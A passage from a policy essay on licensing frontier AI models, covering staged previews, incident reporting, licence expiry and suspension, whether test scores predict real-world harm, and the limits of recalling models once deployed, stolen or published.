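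A preview has to be large enough to reveal rare problems. If a model does something seriously wrong in one conversation out of a million, it would take about 3 million conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once. A thousand users having 100 conversations each a day would reach that number in a month. But trusted partners are unlikely to attempt a crime with the model, so a preview is a much better test for accidents than for misuse. To learn about misuse, the developer would have to add ordinary users gradually and watch for attempts to get past the safeguards.

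The licence would therefore need monitoring duties. Anthropic proposes that developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Such incidents are difficult to define. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable attack. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out California's frontier AI law, also asks how officials should sort the reports they receive. A list of examples, with an instruction to report doubtful cases, could be ready much sooner than a perfect definition, but the agency would then have to read more reports about trivial events.

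An expiry date on a conditional licence would make the developer come back with evidence, as the EU's yearly renewals do for medicines. A year is a long time for a frontier model, since new tools and jailbreaks can make it more dangerous within weeks. A six-month term would match how often Anthropic thinks developers should publish risk reports.

Renewals take up reviewers' time, however. In the one-queue example, the team has five spare days for every model. A single five-day renewal per model would use up all of that time, and the queue would grow without limit. An agency that wants licences to expire needs more staff, or a rule that developers retire most old models instead of renewing their licences.

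The agency would need the power to suspend a licence in an emergency. Anthropic suggests that it should be able to act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and should have to treat equally capable models alike. Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to persuade a court first. If the danger was imminent, the agency could act before going to court, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Sexton likewise wants decisions to block or release a model to be limited in time and reversible where possible.

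Judges may struggle with the technical evidence. A comment on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, an online analysis of an earlier licensing bill, sensibly proposes that experts decide the technical question and judges make sure the process is fair.

The developer also has to be able to carry out a suspension. Anthropic had to take Fable 5 offline for everyone because it could not identify foreign users. A licence could list smaller steps in advance, such as switching off the model's internet access, blocking one kind of request or limiting access to the trusted partners again. The developer could test these steps before launch, and a hospital using the model for harmless work would not suddenly lose access.

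### Do test scores predict harm?

If regulators licensed AI models based on test scores, the scores would be surrogates for real-world harm, as tumour shrinkage is a surrogate in a cancer trial. To validate the scores the way cancer researchers validate their surrogates, regulators would have to compare many models' scores with the harm each model later caused. No such record exists, and one covering the worst harms would require those harms to have happened, which nobody should want.

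A test score predicts harm only if the model can do the same thing outside the test and someone can use that ability to cause damage. The second condition depends on the attacker's skill, the safeguards and the victim's defences. Cybersecurity tests meet the first condition fairly well, because breaking into real software in a test is very close to the dangerous act. A set of questions about viruses is much weaker evidence, because a model may answer them correctly and still be unable to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work.

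Regulators could measure that gap with a randomised experiment. Some volunteers would attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model's help and others with ordinary web searches. If the volunteers using the model did no better, its high score on the questions would be less alarming.

A high score is a sound reason to restrict a model, but a low score alone is a poor reason to release it, because a model that fails to write a working attack may only have needed better instructions, more attempts or another tool. Scores also become less informative once licences depend on them. Unlike drug companies, which can't train a molecule to do well in a clinical trial, AI developers can train a model on questions like those in the test.

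The choice of test can matter more than the wording of the law. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government-set safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, and somebody would have to turn those standards into tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with the companies and outside researchers to develop measures of how far AI is speeding up its own development. Khan accepts that companies have much of the expertise but warns that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. Khan proposes that the agency publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text.

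For common harms, incident reports could eventually serve as the confirmatory trial. If licensed models with high scores on a fraud test are involved in no more fraud than the others, the agency should change the test. This doesn't work for a biological attack, because the evidence would come only from the attack itself. Conditional licences make sense for risks that show up early and that the developer can still stop. If a model's tests leave serious doubt about whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer should have to resolve that doubt before release.

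### What a regulator can recall

A suspension works only on copies that somebody still controls. Ball's draft statute distinguishes between running a model on the developer's servers, putting it on users' devices and publishing its weights, and theft is a fourth case.

| Where the model is | What a suspension can do | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Cut off every user | Code and advice that users already have, and models trained on its answers |
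| Users' devices | Disable it through an update | Devices that are offline or altered |
| In a thief's hands | Nothing directly | The stolen copies |
| Published on the internet | Remove the official download and stop law-abiding companies from offering it | Every copy already downloaded |

Even under the safest arrangement in the table, a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic wants official channels for developers to report such attempts to the government and to each other.

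If a model's files are stolen, whoever has them can ignore the licence's conditions by removing the safeguards, using the model past the expiry date and not reporting incidents. Security therefore has to be a condition of getting the licence, and the agency should check it before the launch. Anthropic would apply similar requirements to outside evaluators whose access could be misused, such as those given a version without safeguards. A staged release may also be riskier than it looks if the trusted partners receive the files and not just a connection to the developer's servers.

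A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot see how the model is used afterwards. Khan points out that incident reporting depends on the developer being able to observe the released model, so it would not cover open models. A licence to publish weights should rest on the evidence available when it is granted, because the model cannot be recalled if later evidence counts against it.

The agency could still gather some of that evidence first. A developer might offer the model on its own servers for six months, report incidents, and then apply separately to publish the weights. The delay would give software companies time to repair the flaws the model can find. Open-model developers would lose some of their advantage, and researchers who need the weights would have to wait. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* goes further, proposing to let anyone train models two or three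 generations behind the frontier without oversight. That may be reasonable for hacking risks if defences keep improving. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon could still do so two generations later, so its age alone would not be a good reason to publish it.
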